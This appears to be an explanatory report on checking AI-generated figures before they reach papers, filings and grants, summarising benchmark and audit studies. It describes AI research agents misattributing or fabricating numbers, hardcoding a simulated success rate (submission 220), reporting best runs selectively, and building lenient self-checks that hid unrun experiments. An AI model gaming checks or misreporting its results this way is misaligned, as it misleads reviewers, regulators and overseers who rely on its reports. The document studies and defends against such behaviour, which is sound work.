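# Human checks on AI-generated figures before they enter papers, regulatory filings and grant applications

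## What a verification checkpoint is and where it can sit

A verification checkpoint is a point in a piece of work where a named person must check a number before it goes any further. Engineers, auditors and statisticians used such checks long before AI came into their work. The checks have drawn new attention because numbers now also come from AI agents, meaning AI systems that run code, use tools and write up results over many steps with little human input.

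*Autonomous LLM-driven research from data to human-verifiable research papers* (Ifargan, Hafner and colleagues, 2024) describes an early example, a platform called data-to-paper. A person supplies a dataset with a description of its contents. Language models then propose a hypothesis, write and debug the analysis code, build the tables and write the manuscript section by section. Work of this kind can end up in a journal article, a submission to a drug regulator, a company's accounts or a grant application.

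The readers of such a document are usually far removed from the analysis. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, point out that a human analyst can answer questions about a report, whereas the readers of an agent's report often never see the code, logs or intermediate files. Someone has to check the figures against the analysis that produced them, and the practical problem is deciding when to do it.

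### The path of one number

In an invented example, a hospital research group asks an agent to build a model that decides whether a chest X-ray shows pneumonia. The group sets aside 1,000 images for testing. Training starts from random settings, so the agent trains the model five times. The best run gets 870 test images right, an accuracy of 0.87. The other four runs score 0.84, 0.84, 0.83 and 0.82, and the mean of all five is 0.84.

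A script first produces the number by loading the images, training the model and counting the correct answers. Mistakes at this stage are errors of analysis. For example, the script might include some of the test images in the training data, so that the model has already been trained on the answers, or it might count only the images that loaded properly. Either mistake can occur without crashing the script, and the output looks normal.

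Next the script saves the value in a result file, in a line such as "accuracy: 0.870". If the label is only "accuracy", nobody can tell later whether the value refers to the training images or the test images. A new run may overwrite an old result. A run that crashes may leave last week's file in place, and the agent then mistakes last week's value for today's.

The agent then reads the files and writes in its summary that "the model reaches 0.87", leaving out that there were five runs and how much their results varied. At this stage, the agent can also write a number that no file supports, for instance for a comparison that the plan called for but the agent never ran. Alfaqeeh and colleagues accept only machine-written result files as evidence and exclude the agent's own notes, because a number in prose does not show that an experiment produced it.

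The number goes from the summary into a draft table, where it can end up in the wrong row or column. For example, a standard deviation can appear where a mean belongs. If the agent later reruns the analysis, the table is out of date and nothing on the page shows this.

The last place a checkpoint can sit is the document that the group submits. At this stage people are editing for length and style, and someone might shorten "0.87 on 1,000 test images from one hospital" to "detects pneumonia with 87% accuracy". A co-author might correct the table but forget to update the abstract. By then, most of the team has stopped opening the files.

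The run record is the code, logs, settings and result files that the analysis leaves behind. A reported number is one numerical result in the document, together with the sentence or table cell that states what it measures. It is traceable if the run record gives that value for the same experiment, metric and model. Alfaqeeh and colleagues use the same test and allow for rounding.

### Four kinds of error

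| Kind of error | Invented example | What the run record holds |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated | "The older model scores 0.79", though the agent never ran the older model | No run of that model |
| Misattributed | "0.93 on the test images", where 0.93 is the accuracy on the training images | The value, under a different label |
| Selectively reported | "The model reaches 0.87", with no word of the four weaker runs | The value, correctly labelled, beside the others |
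| Correctly copied from an unsound analysis | "0.87 on unseen images", though 300 of them were also in the training data | The value, correctly labelled, and a fault in the code |

A number is fabricated if no analysis of the kind described produced it. This is hard to establish from files alone, and studies differ on what counts as fabricated. Alfaqeeh and colleagues label a value "not found" when no entry in the files supports it. They do not call this fabrication, because the agent may have computed the value and never saved it. The term also covers accidents, such as typing 0.78 for 0.87, since no analysis produced 0.78.

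Misattributed numbers are real values in the wrong place. They are easy to miss because a checker who searches the files for the value will find it. They made up most of the unsupported numbers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues examined.

In selective reporting, no single number is false, and the fault is in what the document leaves out. The model did reach 0.87, but only in one run. Nobody can detect the omission by looking only at the reported number and its source. The document may omit datasets or metrics as well as runs.

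Comparing the document with the result file, however carefully, would also miss the last kind of error, in which the code scores well without doing what the text describes. The Kempner Institute's *Agentic AI in Research*, a handbook page for researchers at Harvard, gives two ways an agent can write such code, by leaking test data into the training or by optimising the metric instead of the task. It advises reading the code behind a reported result.

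### Four places for a check

A plan check happens before the analysis runs. The checker sees a description of the data, the metric and the method but no results, so nobody can pick a metric because it makes the model look good. Eigner, Süli and Hollós (2026), in *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute*, include a plan check in their framework for AI-produced results. A person first states the claims and the conditions for accepting them. In the statistical version, the agent then writes all the analysis code and freezes it before the first test runs. If the plan leaves a detail open, published default rules settle it in advance (for example, two-sided tests and a significance threshold of 0.05). For the X-ray study, a plan check might define the reported result as "mean accuracy over five runs, on 1,000 images that play no part in training". The checker cannot yet know whether the agent will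 follow the plan.

A run check comes after the analysis and before the writing. The checker can open the code, the logs and all the runs, including those that nobody means to report. Someone who reads the script can find the overlap between training and test images, and can also find that 0.87 was the best of five. A run check can't catch copying errors, because nobody has copied anything yet. It also depends on how complete the record is. If the agent kept the good run and deleted the rest, the checker sees only the good run. Some set-ups guard against this by requiring the record. For example, agents that attempt *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of open research problems, have to hand in their code and logs along with the paper. *Paper Pilot* (Jha, Chaudhary and Kulkarni, 2026), a scheme for writing manuscripts with AI under human approval, places an "evidence approval" gate at about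 this point, where an unsupported number or a missing result file is enough to stop the work.

The release check covers every reported number in the final text, after the last edit and before submission. The checker traces each number from the document back to the run record. This can be slow, but a system can shorten the work. In manuscripts from data-to-paper, each number in the text links to a note with its formula, the note to a table, the table to an output file, and the output file to the lines of code that made it. A release check is well suited to finding fabricated numbers, misattributed numbers and abstracts that were not updated. It works less well for the other two kinds of problem. If a checker traces 0.87 to its file and finds 0.87 there, the number passes unless the instructions also cover the neighbouring folders and the script.

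Any change to a number, or to the words that describe it, after the checkpoint invalidates the check for that number. Jha and colleagues require a changed passage to go back through the audit when the revision adds a metric, a comparison or an interpretation of a result.

Outside review is the check that a journal, regulator or funder makes after submission, when the number has already left the organisation. The reviewer may know the subject better than anyone on the team and has no stake in the result. A good referee can notice from the document alone that two tables disagree, or that 0.87 is suspiciously high for so few training images. But Alfaqeeh and colleagues note that in conventional publishing the outputs of a run are unavailable to the reader. Without them, a referee cannot tell whether a number is an average or the best of five runs.

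An organisation can use several of these. Eigner and colleagues have four points at which a person decides, Jha and colleagues have eight gates, and the Kempner Institute's diagram puts the researcher's review at the hypothesis, coding and drafting stages. Each extra check takes somebody's time, so more gates are not automatically better.

### Signatures, proofreading and automated tests

Nuclear engineering has a useful term for a checkpoint, the "hold point". The Code of Federal Regulations' *Quality Assurance Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants and Fuel Reprocessing Plants* provide for hold points "beyond which work shall not proceed without the consent" of a designated representative. They also require that the inspector be someone other than the person who did the work, and that the inspection record include at least the inspector's identity, the type of observation, the results, whether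 the results were acceptable, and what was done about any deficiencies.

A signature is useful because it records that a person accepts responsibility, but that person may have signed without opening a single file. A record of a real check on a reported number would need at least the number, the file or run the checker compared it with, and the outcome. The evidence record in *Paper Pilot* has fields for these, along with the approver's role and the time of approval.

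Proofreading is also different. An editor who reads the X-ray paper for sense has no reason to question "an accuracy of 0.87", and would have no reason to question 0.84 or 0.91 either. Good prose may even make errors easier to miss. The Kempner Institute warns that fluent output invites over-trust, an instance of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with less scrutiny than it needs.

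Automated tests are harder to classify because they do check numbers, faster than people and without tiring. Eigner and colleagues distinguish three parts of a test. The claim is what the author states in the paper, the artefact is what runs, such as a statistical script, and the verdict is what the tool reports. A sound tool gives a reliable verdict on the artefact, but doesn't establish that the artefact matches the claim. For example, a test can correctly pass a script that analyses a different group of patients from the one the paper describes.

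Alfaqeeh and colleagues give a real example in which an agent's paper reports a score of 0.1000 for a model. That value occurs 24 times in the agent's files, so the number passes a simple search. But the closest match is a configuration setting, and the human annotators judged that the number did not come from the result the sentence describes.

Using a second AI model for the comparison does not remove the difficulty because, as Eigner and colleagues observe, two systems that misread a claim in the same way will agree with each other. Jha and colleagues therefore let AI reviewers advise but never approve. It seems sensible to have automated tests do the bulk of the comparison and direct a person to the doubtful cases, as long as the record distinguishes automated checks from human ones. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of AI question-answering systems,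 is a good example. Its ledger maps each sentence and table cell to a file and a line, and the paper reports that every row has passed a mechanical check but independent human sign-off is still pending.

### Catch rate and false alarms

Two figures describe how well a check works. Suppose a document contains 25 reported numbers, 5 of them wrong. A checker flags 6 numbers, of which 4 are wrong and 2 are correct.

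The catch rate is the share of wrong numbers that the check finds, here 4 out of 5, or 80%. A false alarm is a flag on a correct number. The check flags 2 of the 20 correct numbers, a false alarm rate of 10%. The remaining 19 numbers pass, and 1 of those is wrong.

Neither figure is enough alone. A checker who flags everything has a catch rate of 100% but saves nobody any work. False alarms take time because someone has to go back to the run record for each one, and a team that treats every flag as proof of error will delete sound results. A catch rate also depends on the mix of errors. If the 5 wrong numbers were all typing slips, the 80% catch rate doesn't show how well the same checker would catch leaked test data.

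Published studies often measure how well a check confirms good numbers rather than how well it catches wrong ones. Alfaqeeh and colleagues use "recall" for the share of traceable numbers that their checking program confirms. If every unconfirmed number counts as flagged, and the wrong numbers are the untraceable ones, the invented document gives a recall of 18 out of 20, or 90%, and a catch rate of 80%. They also track the share of unconfirmed numbers that are in fact traceable, which here would be 2 out of 6, or about 33%. These three percentages describe the same check and are easy to confuse.

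### Why the destination matters

A wrong number that gets past the checks has different consequences in different documents. In a journal article, authors can publish a correction, or retract the paper if the error is bad enough, and honest authors do. But other researchers may have relied on the number in the meantime.

A regulatory filing or a grant application is also a statement to a body that will act on it, for example by granting a licence or paying out money. A false figure there can carry legal liability. The rules for licensing US nuclear plants, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Domestic Licensing of Production and Utilization Facilities* (2021), have sections headed "Completeness and accuracy of information" and "Deliberate misconduct". Delegating the analysis to an AI agent is probably not much of a defence, since under the nuclear quality criteria an applicant may hand quality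 assurance work to contractors or consultants but remains responsible for it. The Kempner Institute likewise tells researchers that they answer for what they publish, however they produced it.

An organisation might accept a lighter release check for a paper and rely on referees, readers and a later correction to deal with some of the remaining errors. The release check matters more for a filing, because it is the last chance to fix a number before the organisation formally vouches for it.

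## Nine research agents: tracing reported numbers to their source

Much of the detailed evidence on whether agents' numbers match their run records comes from *Into the Unknown*, a benchmark of open research problems published in October 2026. The benchmark team released the agents' papers and complete working directories, so other researchers could trace individual numbers.

### Fifteen problems and an integrity gate

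Ten scientists, most of them current or former staff of US Department of Energy laboratories, contributed fifteen papers in fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science. For each paper, one of its authors proposed a follow-up study that nobody had published and set out the conditions a good one would have to meet. One task is to find out how much hardware noise a quantum computing method can tolerate before its output fails.

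An agent received the original paper with its code and data. It had to run the experiments and write the follow-up paper, with internet access and no time limit. When it stopped, the team restarted it to review and improve its own work, for up to five rounds. The instructions included rules of conduct, one of which was that every number in the paper must trace to an entry in the logs.

Nine agents each attempted all fifteen problems, producing 135 submissions. An AI judge, OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra, graded each submission four times against a list of criteria, and the team combined the four gradings by majority. Only 21 submissions passed the integrity gate, which required them to meet every integrity criterion, about 18 on average.

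All 21 passes came from three agents. GPT-6-Astra passed on 11 of its 15 papers, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol on 6 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on 4. The other six agents (three more Claude models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3) never passed. The all-or-nothing gate is harsh, since Claude Opus 5.5 met 90% of the integrity criteria and still failed on 11 papers. But the gap between agents would remain under a looser gate. If meeting 90% of the criteria were enough, the three leaders would pass on 13, 9 and 9 papers, and the other six would still pass on none.

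Alfaqeeh and colleagues reviewed all 540 gradings to see which criteria the agents failed. The agents did worst on criteria that compare the paper with the work behind it. Agreement between paper and code failed in 52% of cases and traceability of numbers in 38%. The judge almost never found signs of outright cheating, such as results typed directly into the code (1%). In typical failures, a paper claimed 400 training epochs (passes through the training data) when the logs showed 320, or ten random seeds when the agent had run nine. Another paper described a model term that the final simulation never applied. A release check against the result files could find a wrong epoch count, but somebody would have to read the code to notice the missing term.

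The judge recorded selective reporting in only 5% of cases. I would not rely on that figure, because agents in InnovationEval, another 2026 evaluation, often submitted the best of many near-identical runs.

The rates also differ widely between agents. GPT-6-Astra failed none of the criteria for agreement between paper and code, GPT-5.6-Sol failed 16%, Claude Opus 5.5 failed 28%, and the rest failed between 56% and 84%. An organisation that measures its error rate with one agent therefore can't assume the same rate after switching to another.

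Run length seems to be a poor guide to which papers need the most checking. Papers that passed the gate took a median of 2.3 hours and those that failed took 9.2, but the weaker agents also tended to run longer. Once Alfaqeeh and colleagues controlled for the agent and the task, the link between run length and failure disappeared.

The agents' own checks did not help much either. The benchmark team read 64 of the runs and found lenient self-checking in 58. In one, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings, but its launch script included them at only one. The agent then built a completion checker from the launch script's list. The checker reported 41 of 41 runs complete, although four planned experiments had never started. A person could have found the gap by counting the runs and comparing the total with the original plan.

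### Two AI judges, two pass rates

GPT-6-Astra was both the judge and the highest-scoring agent, an obvious reason for suspicion, so Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the submissions with the same instructions and criteria. Claude passed 12 of them through the integrity gate, including 7 that GPT-6-Astra had failed. GPT-6-Astra had passed 6, and Claude failed 1 of those.

Both judges ranked the vendors in the same order, finding the fewest failures in papers by OpenAI's agents and the most in papers by open-weight models, which anyone can download. GPT-6-Astra's ranking therefore can't be due only to favouritism towards its own vendor. Claude was more lenient than GPT-6-Astra towards every vendor's agents, and most of all towards Anthropic's, but with only 30 papers that extra leniency could be chance. The two judges also ran in different software, which may explain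 some of their disagreement.

A model judge's verdict can also change when it grades the same submission again. The benchmark team had both models grade the same 52 submissions four times. GPT-6-Astra reached the same integrity verdict all four times for 86.5% of them, and Claude Opus 5.5 for 69.2%. Small inconsistencies matter because a single criterion can change the verdict on a whole paper.

Nobody has checked the disputed criteria by hand, so it is unclear which judge is closer to a human expert. The benchmark team compared its grading with the views of the scientists, who read AI-written follow-ups to their own papers. The grading matched all 41 of their judgments on whether a paper had met its goal. But the team asked them only about goals, weaknesses and scientific quality, and did not ask them to trace a number to the logs. The figure of 21 out of 135 is best read as one judge's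 count. The low pass rates of the weaker agents are probably real, but an organisation shouldn't use a single AI judge's pass as its release check.

### Where the unsupported numbers came from

A verdict on a whole paper doesn't show what is wrong with any particular number, so Alfaqeeh and colleagues labelled 256 numbers from 18 submissions by hand. The annotators saw each number in context, next to the three closest entries from the agent's files, and could open other files. Forty-five of the numbers were settings or extraction errors. Of the remaining 211 reported results, 158 were traceable and 53 were not.

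Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 were misattributed, and the annotators could not find the other 6 anywhere in the files. Some of those 6 were quoted from earlier literature, and others looked like calculations the agent had done while writing and never saved.

The raw share of misattributed numbers is 89%, but the researchers had deliberately oversampled numbers that their checking program had already confirmed, in order to test those confirmations. They corrected for this by giving each labelled number a weight equal to the number of such claims in the paper divided by the number sampled. After weighting, 81% of unsupported numbers were misattributed. The weighted figures also imply that between a quarter and a third of all reported results in these papers were unsupported.

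The misattributed numbers fall into a few patterns:

| Pattern | What the paper reports | What the files hold |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation given as a mean | An error of 0.045 for the proposed encoder | 0.0453, a standard deviation from a different run |
| Wrong model | A fidelity of 0.9992 for the proposed method | 0.99920, from the baseline run |
| One run given as an average | A mean error over three seeds | The value for a single seed |
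| Wrong condition | An error of 0.144 for a control with raw input | 0.1437, from a version with a learned encoder |
| Unrelated line | A gate-count multiplier of 1.57 | A timing of 1.57 seconds |

Some of these could change a paper's conclusion. If the 0.9992 is the baseline's result, the paper wrongly reports it as the new method's.

I think the 81% should be read with caution. An agent's files contain thousands of values, so a number it invented might well match one by coincidence, and an annotator could then label it misattributed. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues shifted reported numbers by seven units in the last decimal place, 88% of the altered values still matched some entry in the files. The 1.57 in the table looks like a coincidental match, because it's hard to see why an agent would copy a gate count from a timer. Coincidence is a less likely explanation when the metric is right and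 only the model or condition is wrong. Alfaqeeh and colleagues consider coincidences rare among the labelled numbers, and they may be right, but the split can't rule out a fair amount of invention.

The labels also have weaknesses. Both annotators belonged to the research team. They agreed on 94% of the 48 numbers they both labelled, but only after the first annotator had revised four labels that broke the written rules. An AI assistant had helped find those four. When the same annotator relabelled 20 earlier numbers without seeing the original labels, 5 changed, all towards "misattributed", which suggests the annotators were, if anything, too generous to the agents.

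### Why searching for the value fails

The obvious way to check a number, searching the files for it, missed most untraceable numbers when Alfaqeeh and colleagues tested it. The search accepted 87% of them in one sample and 95% in the other. Over all 211 results, it accepted every traceable number and 50 of the 53 untraceable ones, a catch rate of about 6%.

Such a search cannot catch misattributed numbers. It can also miss other wrong numbers, because a two- or three-digit value will often match some loss value, timing or setting by chance after rounding.

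A narrower search should do better because it produces fewer chance matches. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) includes a checklist for reviewers of AI-written papers, who must compare every number in the tables with one designated results file and confirm that the logs show real training runs and that the code implements the method in the paper. But even in a single file, a standard deviation may be one line below the mean, so the reviewer still has to read the labels.

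### A checker that reads the labels

Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program to automate this reading. It uses no language model and gives the same answer every time. It opens the result files, whereas tools such as statcheck and GRIM test whether the statistics in a paper are consistent with each other.

It first collects the numbers to check, which are any with a decimal point, percent sign or exponent and at least two significant digits. With each number it keeps the surrounding 160 characters of text or, if the number is in a table, the row label, column header and caption. It then collects every value in the agent's machine-written result files, along with the words that label it, such as a column header, a log line or a name like "half_chain_entropy_bits".

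**Value match.** The program looks for entries that round to the reported number. If the number has *d* decimal places, an entry matches when it differs by at most half a unit in the last place, or ½ × 10⁻ᵈ. An entry of 0.87487 matches a reported 0.8749 because the difference of 0.00003 is below 0.00005. Percentages also match their decimal equivalents, so 8.04% matches 0.0804. From this step on, the program ignores matches in bulk data such as long arrays, because summary results rarely come from there.

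**Context score.** Next, the program measures how well the words around the reported number agree with the words that label each matching entry. If C is the set of words around the number and E is the set of words attached to the entry, the score is

s = |C ∩ E| / (√|C ∪ E| × √|C|)

The top of the fraction counts the words shared by the text around the number and the entry's label. The bottom lowers the score of entries with long, generic labels, which would otherwise overlap with everything. Suppose there are 9 words around the number and 10 attached to the entry, and 3 are shared. That makes 16 different words, and the score is 3 / (4 × 3) = 0.25. If the entry had 8 words and shared only 1, there would again be 16 different words, but the score would be 1 / 12, or about 0.08. The program keeps the best score if it is at least 0.12.

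**Decoy test.** A good score can still be luck, especially in a file full of similar results with similar names. The program therefore repeats the scoring with ten false values, made by moving the reported number up and down by 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 units in its last decimal place. For 0.8749 the decoys run from 0.8739 to 0.8759. It then calculates

p = (1 + number of decoys that score at least as well) / 11

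and requires p to be no more than 0.1. If no decoy does as well as the real number, p is 1/11, or 0.09, and the number passes. A single decoy that does as well raises p to 2/11, or 0.18, and the number fails.

A number that passes all three steps is "certified". For example, one of the agents' papers reports that a "half-chain entropy" rises to 0.8749 bits. Two entries match the value, and the better match is 0.87487, under the name "half_chain_entropy_bits". It scores 0.38 and no decoy does as well, so the program certifies the number.

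The other example is the 0.1000 whose closest match was a configuration setting. That entry's context score is 0.11, just below the threshold of 0.12, so the program doesn't certify the number. With a threshold of 0.10, the number would have passed on context, and only the decoy test could have prevented certification.

### How well the checker did

The program certified 85 of the 211 labelled results, and 78 of those (92%) were traceable. Alfaqeeh and colleagues fixed the thresholds before they labelled anything, so they could not have tuned the thresholds to fit the answers. On the papers they held back for a final test, 27 of 29 certified numbers were traceable. Because the sample is small, the 95% interval for the overall figure is wide, from 84% to 97%.

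The program leaves most numbers undecided, certifying only 23% of the reported results after weighting. Of the numbers it did not certify, 57% were traceable in the final test and 72% in the earlier sample. If every uncertified number counts as flagged, the program caught 46 of the 53 untraceable numbers (87%) but also flagged 80 of the 158 traceable ones (51%). That false alarm rate would be higher in a whole paper, because the labelled sample contained an unusually large share of certified numbers.

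The researchers looked at 37 traceable numbers that the program had missed. These misses don't suggest the numbers were wrong. In 13 cases, the program had found the right entry but its score was just below the cutoff, usually because the sentence reported several numbers and the extra words weakened the match. In 18, another entry scored higher, often a log line or an entry with a generic name. The remaining 6 were in dense grids of similar results, where the decoys scored equally well.

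The context score accounts for nearly all of the separation between traceable numbers and misattributed ones. Adding the decoy test didn't improve precision on the hand-labelled numbers, and it removed some correct certifications. But with the test, only 1.3% of deliberately false values got through, down from 18.9%, so it is worth using if an agent might invent a number that happens to be close to a real one.

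Alfaqeeh and colleagues also tried Claude Opus 5.5 as a verifier. They gave it the annotators' written guide, the context of each number and the same three closest entries, and asked it to label the number. It recognised 95% of the traceable numbers, far more than the program did. But it also accepted 19 of the 47 misattributed numbers, so it caught only 60% of the most common type of error. It caught all 6 numbers that the annotators couldn't find.

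The methods work better together. The researchers compared them on the 129 results that they had not used for any tuning, of which 94 were traceable and 35 were not:

| Method | Numbers accepted | Untraceable numbers accepted (of 35) | Traceable numbers not accepted (of 94) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for the value | 127 | 33 | 0 |
| Checking program | 57 | 6 | 43 |
| AI verifier | 102 | 11 | 3 |
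| Program and AI verifier both accept | 52 | 1 | 43 |

When the program and the AI verifier both accepted a number, it was traceable in 51 of 52 cases. Requiring the verifier's agreement removed 5 of the program's 6 errors without rejecting any traceable number the program had accepted. The result is encouraging, but it comes from a preprint and rests on 52 numbers from one benchmark.

### Headline numbers and the rest

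Alfaqeeh and colleagues then ran the program on the 99 of 135 submissions it could handle. Most of the others had files too large to process. On average, the program certified 76% of the numbers in GPT-6-Astra's papers and 63% in GPT-5.6-Sol's, but only 8% to 17% for each of the other seven agents.

Claude Opus 5.5 was among those seven, at 14%, even though the AI judge had rated its integrity about as highly as GPT-5.6-Sol's. The researchers hypothesize that the judge looked mainly at headline results because it had only two or three criteria per paper on whether numbers could be traced. Claude Opus 5.5 may report its headline results correctly and be careless with the rest. The researchers read 14 of its uncertified numbers and found that some were traceable but appeared in crowded sentences, while others were in no file.

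I'm not convinced that the whole gap reflects the quality of reporting. The researchers argue that the program treats agents equally, because it certified 50% of the traceable numbers from GPT-5.6-Sol and 49% of those from the other agents. But they had drawn about 40% of each sample from certified numbers, whatever the real share in the paper, and this pushes the two percentages together. GPT-5.6-Sol and GPT-6-Astra may give their results clearer names, which would help a checker but wouldn't mean that they make fewer mistakes.

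A release check that covers only the abstract and the main table could miss most of a paper's errors. If there is no time to check every number, it seems better to also check a random sample of numbers from the rest of the text.

### What to ask about a number

The most useful question for a person checking a number is which run produced it. Checking only whether the number appears in the files is quicker but nearly useless. Once the checker has found the run, the patterns of misattribution suggest checking whether the value is a mean or a standard deviation, which model and condition it belongs to, and how many runs it covers.

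Automated checks can reduce the number of results a person has to check. Of the 129 results in the comparison, the program and the AI verifier together would have cleared 52 and left 77 for a person. Of those 77, 34 were untraceable and 43 were fine, so deleting everything uncertified would have removed more good numbers than bad ones. When a result is not certified, a person should open the run record before treating the number as bad.

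Part of the work belongs earlier, when the agent writes the paper. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) instructs agents to read every figure off the final files, and warns that the write-up's score is halved if a seed count or similar figure contradicts the logs. Alfaqeeh and colleagues recommend inserting values from result files automatically instead of retyping them, and expect this to remove most of the misattribution they saw. It would prevent typing errors, but many agents in the benchmark already inserted computed values this way. An automatic link can still point to the baseline's result instead of the new method's, so someone has to check that each link points to the right one.

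The program also skips whole numbers, because most of them are counts, indices and years, so it would not catch 400 epochs in place of 320, or ten seeds in place of nine. The AI judge gave these errors as typical. A person has to check such numbers against the logs.

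## Agents4Science: rerunning the code behind AI-written papers

Tracing a number to its result file is only useful if the code that wrote the file did what the paper describes. In *FABSCORE*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues tested this by having an AI coding agent read and rerun the code behind 144 AI-written papers. Three automated research systems produced 90 of them. The other 54 were submissions to Agents4Science, a 2025 conference where AI systems were the main authors and people could take part. These submissions therefore also give some evidence on what voluntary human involvement achieves.

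Two of the FabScore researchers had earlier helped build MLR-Bench (2025), a set of open-ended machine learning tasks on which coding agents often produced invented or invalid results. Beel and colleagues (2025) had also found made-up numbers in papers from AI Scientist, one of the three systems.

### A conference with AI as first author

Researchers from Stanford University and the company Together AI held the Agents4Science conference online on 22 October 2025. Its guidance compared the AI agent to a sole first author who does the coding, figures and writing. Human co-authors could offer ideas, check outputs and give feedback, but did not have to. The conference also welcomed papers written without any human input.

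*Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) describes two checklists that authors had to complete. The first, adapted from the machine learning conference NeurIPS, covered methods and ethics. The second asked authors to grade the AI's share of the work at four stages (hypothesis, experimental design, data analysis and writing) from A (at least 95% human) to D (at least 95% AI). The organisers' account does not mention any requirement for authors to compare the reported numbers with the code.

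The conference received 315 submissions, 62 of them incomplete. Three AI models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4) each scored the remaining 253 from 1 to 6. The 79 papers with an average of at least 4 went to human experts, who did not see the AI reviews. The organisers then accepted 48 papers. Authors had no chance to reply to the reviews or revise their work before the decision.

The organisers also ran an automated web search for every cited work. It flagged at least one reference as possibly non-existent in more than half of the reviewed submissions.

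### Four stages and six verdicts

FabScore starts from a paper and the code that came with it. In the main evaluation, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code carried out all four stages.

The agent first extracts the claims. A claim is a number in a table, a figure, or a numerical result in the results section that is not already in a table. The instructions exclude settings, such as the number of training epochs, and the agent does not collect claims from the abstract.

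The agent then reads the code and any stored logs without running anything. It looks for contradictions, such as a paper that describes one model and a script that loads another. Some claims get their verdict at this point because the files already support them or clearly contradict them.

For the remaining claims, the agent runs the relevant experiments. Finally, it gives each claim one of six verdicts:

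| Verdict | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Verified | The code, or a run of it, supports the claim |
| Data fabrication | The code uses different data from the data in the paper |
| Experiment fabrication | The code follows a different procedure from the one in the paper |
| Result fabrication | A run of the code, or a stored log, gives a different value |
| No code files | The authors supplied no relevant code |
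| Insufficient evidence | Some relevant code exists, but too little to decide |

The last two verdicts count as "unverifiable". If a claim has several faults, the agent records only the earliest one in the order data, experiment, result.

"Fabrication" here means a mismatch between the paper and the code or its results, whatever the intent. Inventing a dataset and writing down the wrong dataset name both count, and wrong or non-existent names accounted for 21% of the data fabrications. Ordinary programming bugs also count, as would a misattributed number.

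The comparison also depends on which code the authors shared. If they uploaded a demonstration version and kept the real one on another machine, a genuine result could count as fabricated.

### Half of the claims held up

The 144 papers contained 6,978 claims. FabScore verified 50.0% of them, could not verify 28.8% and classed 21.2% as fabricated. Most of the claims classed as fabricated were experiment fabrication (16.8% of all claims), followed by result fabrication (3.0%) and data fabrication (1.4%).

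Only about 177 of the 1,479 fabricated claims (12%) were labelled as conflicting with a stored log or result file. The true number may be higher, since each claim gets only one label. Even so, a release check that compares the text with the result files would probably miss most of what FabScore found.

The rates differed a great deal between sources:

| Source | Papers | Claims | Verified | Unverifiable | Fabricated | Papers with at least one fabrication |
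|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist | 30 | 1,271 | 82.5% | 3.6% | 13.9% | 43.3% |
| MLR-Agent | 30 | 530 | 41.7% | 7.4% | 50.9% | 50.0% |
| Agents4Science, accepted | 27 | 2,438 | 19.8% | 68.5% | 11.7% | 59.3% |
| Agents4Science, rejected | 27 | 1,387 | 30.0% | 16.5% | 53.6% | 81.5% |
| FARS | 30 | 1,352 | 97.9% | 1.7% | 0.4% | 10.0% |

AI Scientist edits ready-made code and uses fixed datasets, while MLR-Agent starts open-ended projects from scratch. Chen and colleagues suggest that this explains part of the gap between them. FARS, the newest of the three systems, had by far the fewest mismatches, so the overall figure of 21.2% may be too pessimistic for current agents.

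Of the 54 conference submissions, 38 (70.4%) contained at least one fabrication, including 16 of the 27 accepted papers (59.3%). A paper needs only one mismatch to count, and the accepted papers had about 90 claims each.

Accepted papers had a much smaller share of fabricated claims than rejected ones, but FabScore could not determine whether more than two thirds of the claims in accepted papers were fabricated. When unverifiable claims are excluded, the fabricated share in accepted papers is 37%, which is still high but lower than the 64% in rejected papers.

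The 70.4% figure is also not an estimate for the whole conference. Half of the sample is accepted papers, but the organisers accepted only about a fifth of the papers they reviewed. The sample also leaves out papers without available code, including 21 of the 48 accepted ones. Nobody outside the teams behind those papers could do even a basic rerun.

Missing files are a common problem in this field. According to the survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), 83% of AI research systems release their code, but only 38% release the random seeds and the traces of what the agent did.

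### Submission 220: a success rate of 0.85 plus noise

The most common experiment fabrication, at 44.6%, was replacing part of the experiment with simulated or hardcoded values. A hardcoded value is one that a person or agent typed into the program instead of computing.

Submission 220, for example, presents BiCA, a method in which an AI system and a simulated human partner adapt to each other, and reports a success rate of 85.5 ± 4.5%. The paper defines the success rate as the fraction of episodes, or attempts at the task, that reach the goal within the step limit. According to Chen and colleagues, the submitted evaluation script sets a base success rate of 0.85 and uses a random number generator to simulate the measured values, instead of running episodes and counting the successes.

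This is hard to spot from the output. In an invented example, the script draws the values 0.91, 0.80, 0.86, 0.88 and 0.83, then saves their mean, 0.856, and standard deviation, 0.043, under the labels "BiCA" and "success rate". The agent then writes 85.6 ± 4.3% in the paper. Someone who opens the result file will find the right values beside the right labels, and the spread looks like normal variation between runs.

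Alfaqeeh and colleagues' label-reading program could also certify such a number, because it does not examine the code. Rerunning the script might not help either, because new random draws would again average about 0.85, and a fixed random seed would reproduce the reported number exactly.

To tell whether the success rate was measured, the checker has to find the line in the script that computes it and see whether that line uses the outcomes of any episodes. According to FabScore, the line in submission 220 does not. A person who cannot follow the code could ask for the evaluation to be rerun with an untrained model in place of the trained one. A measured success rate should drop sharply, while one generated as 0.85 plus noise would stay near 0.85.

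Submission 220 was not among the papers people checked by hand, so the verdict rests on the coding agent's reading of the script. The preprint *Co-Alignment* (2025) appears to describe the same work, because it reports the same method name and success rate. In its comparison of versions of the method, the best version succeeds only 15.6% of the time. There may be an innocent explanation, such as shorter training, but a referee could have asked about the difference between the two success rates without seeing any code.

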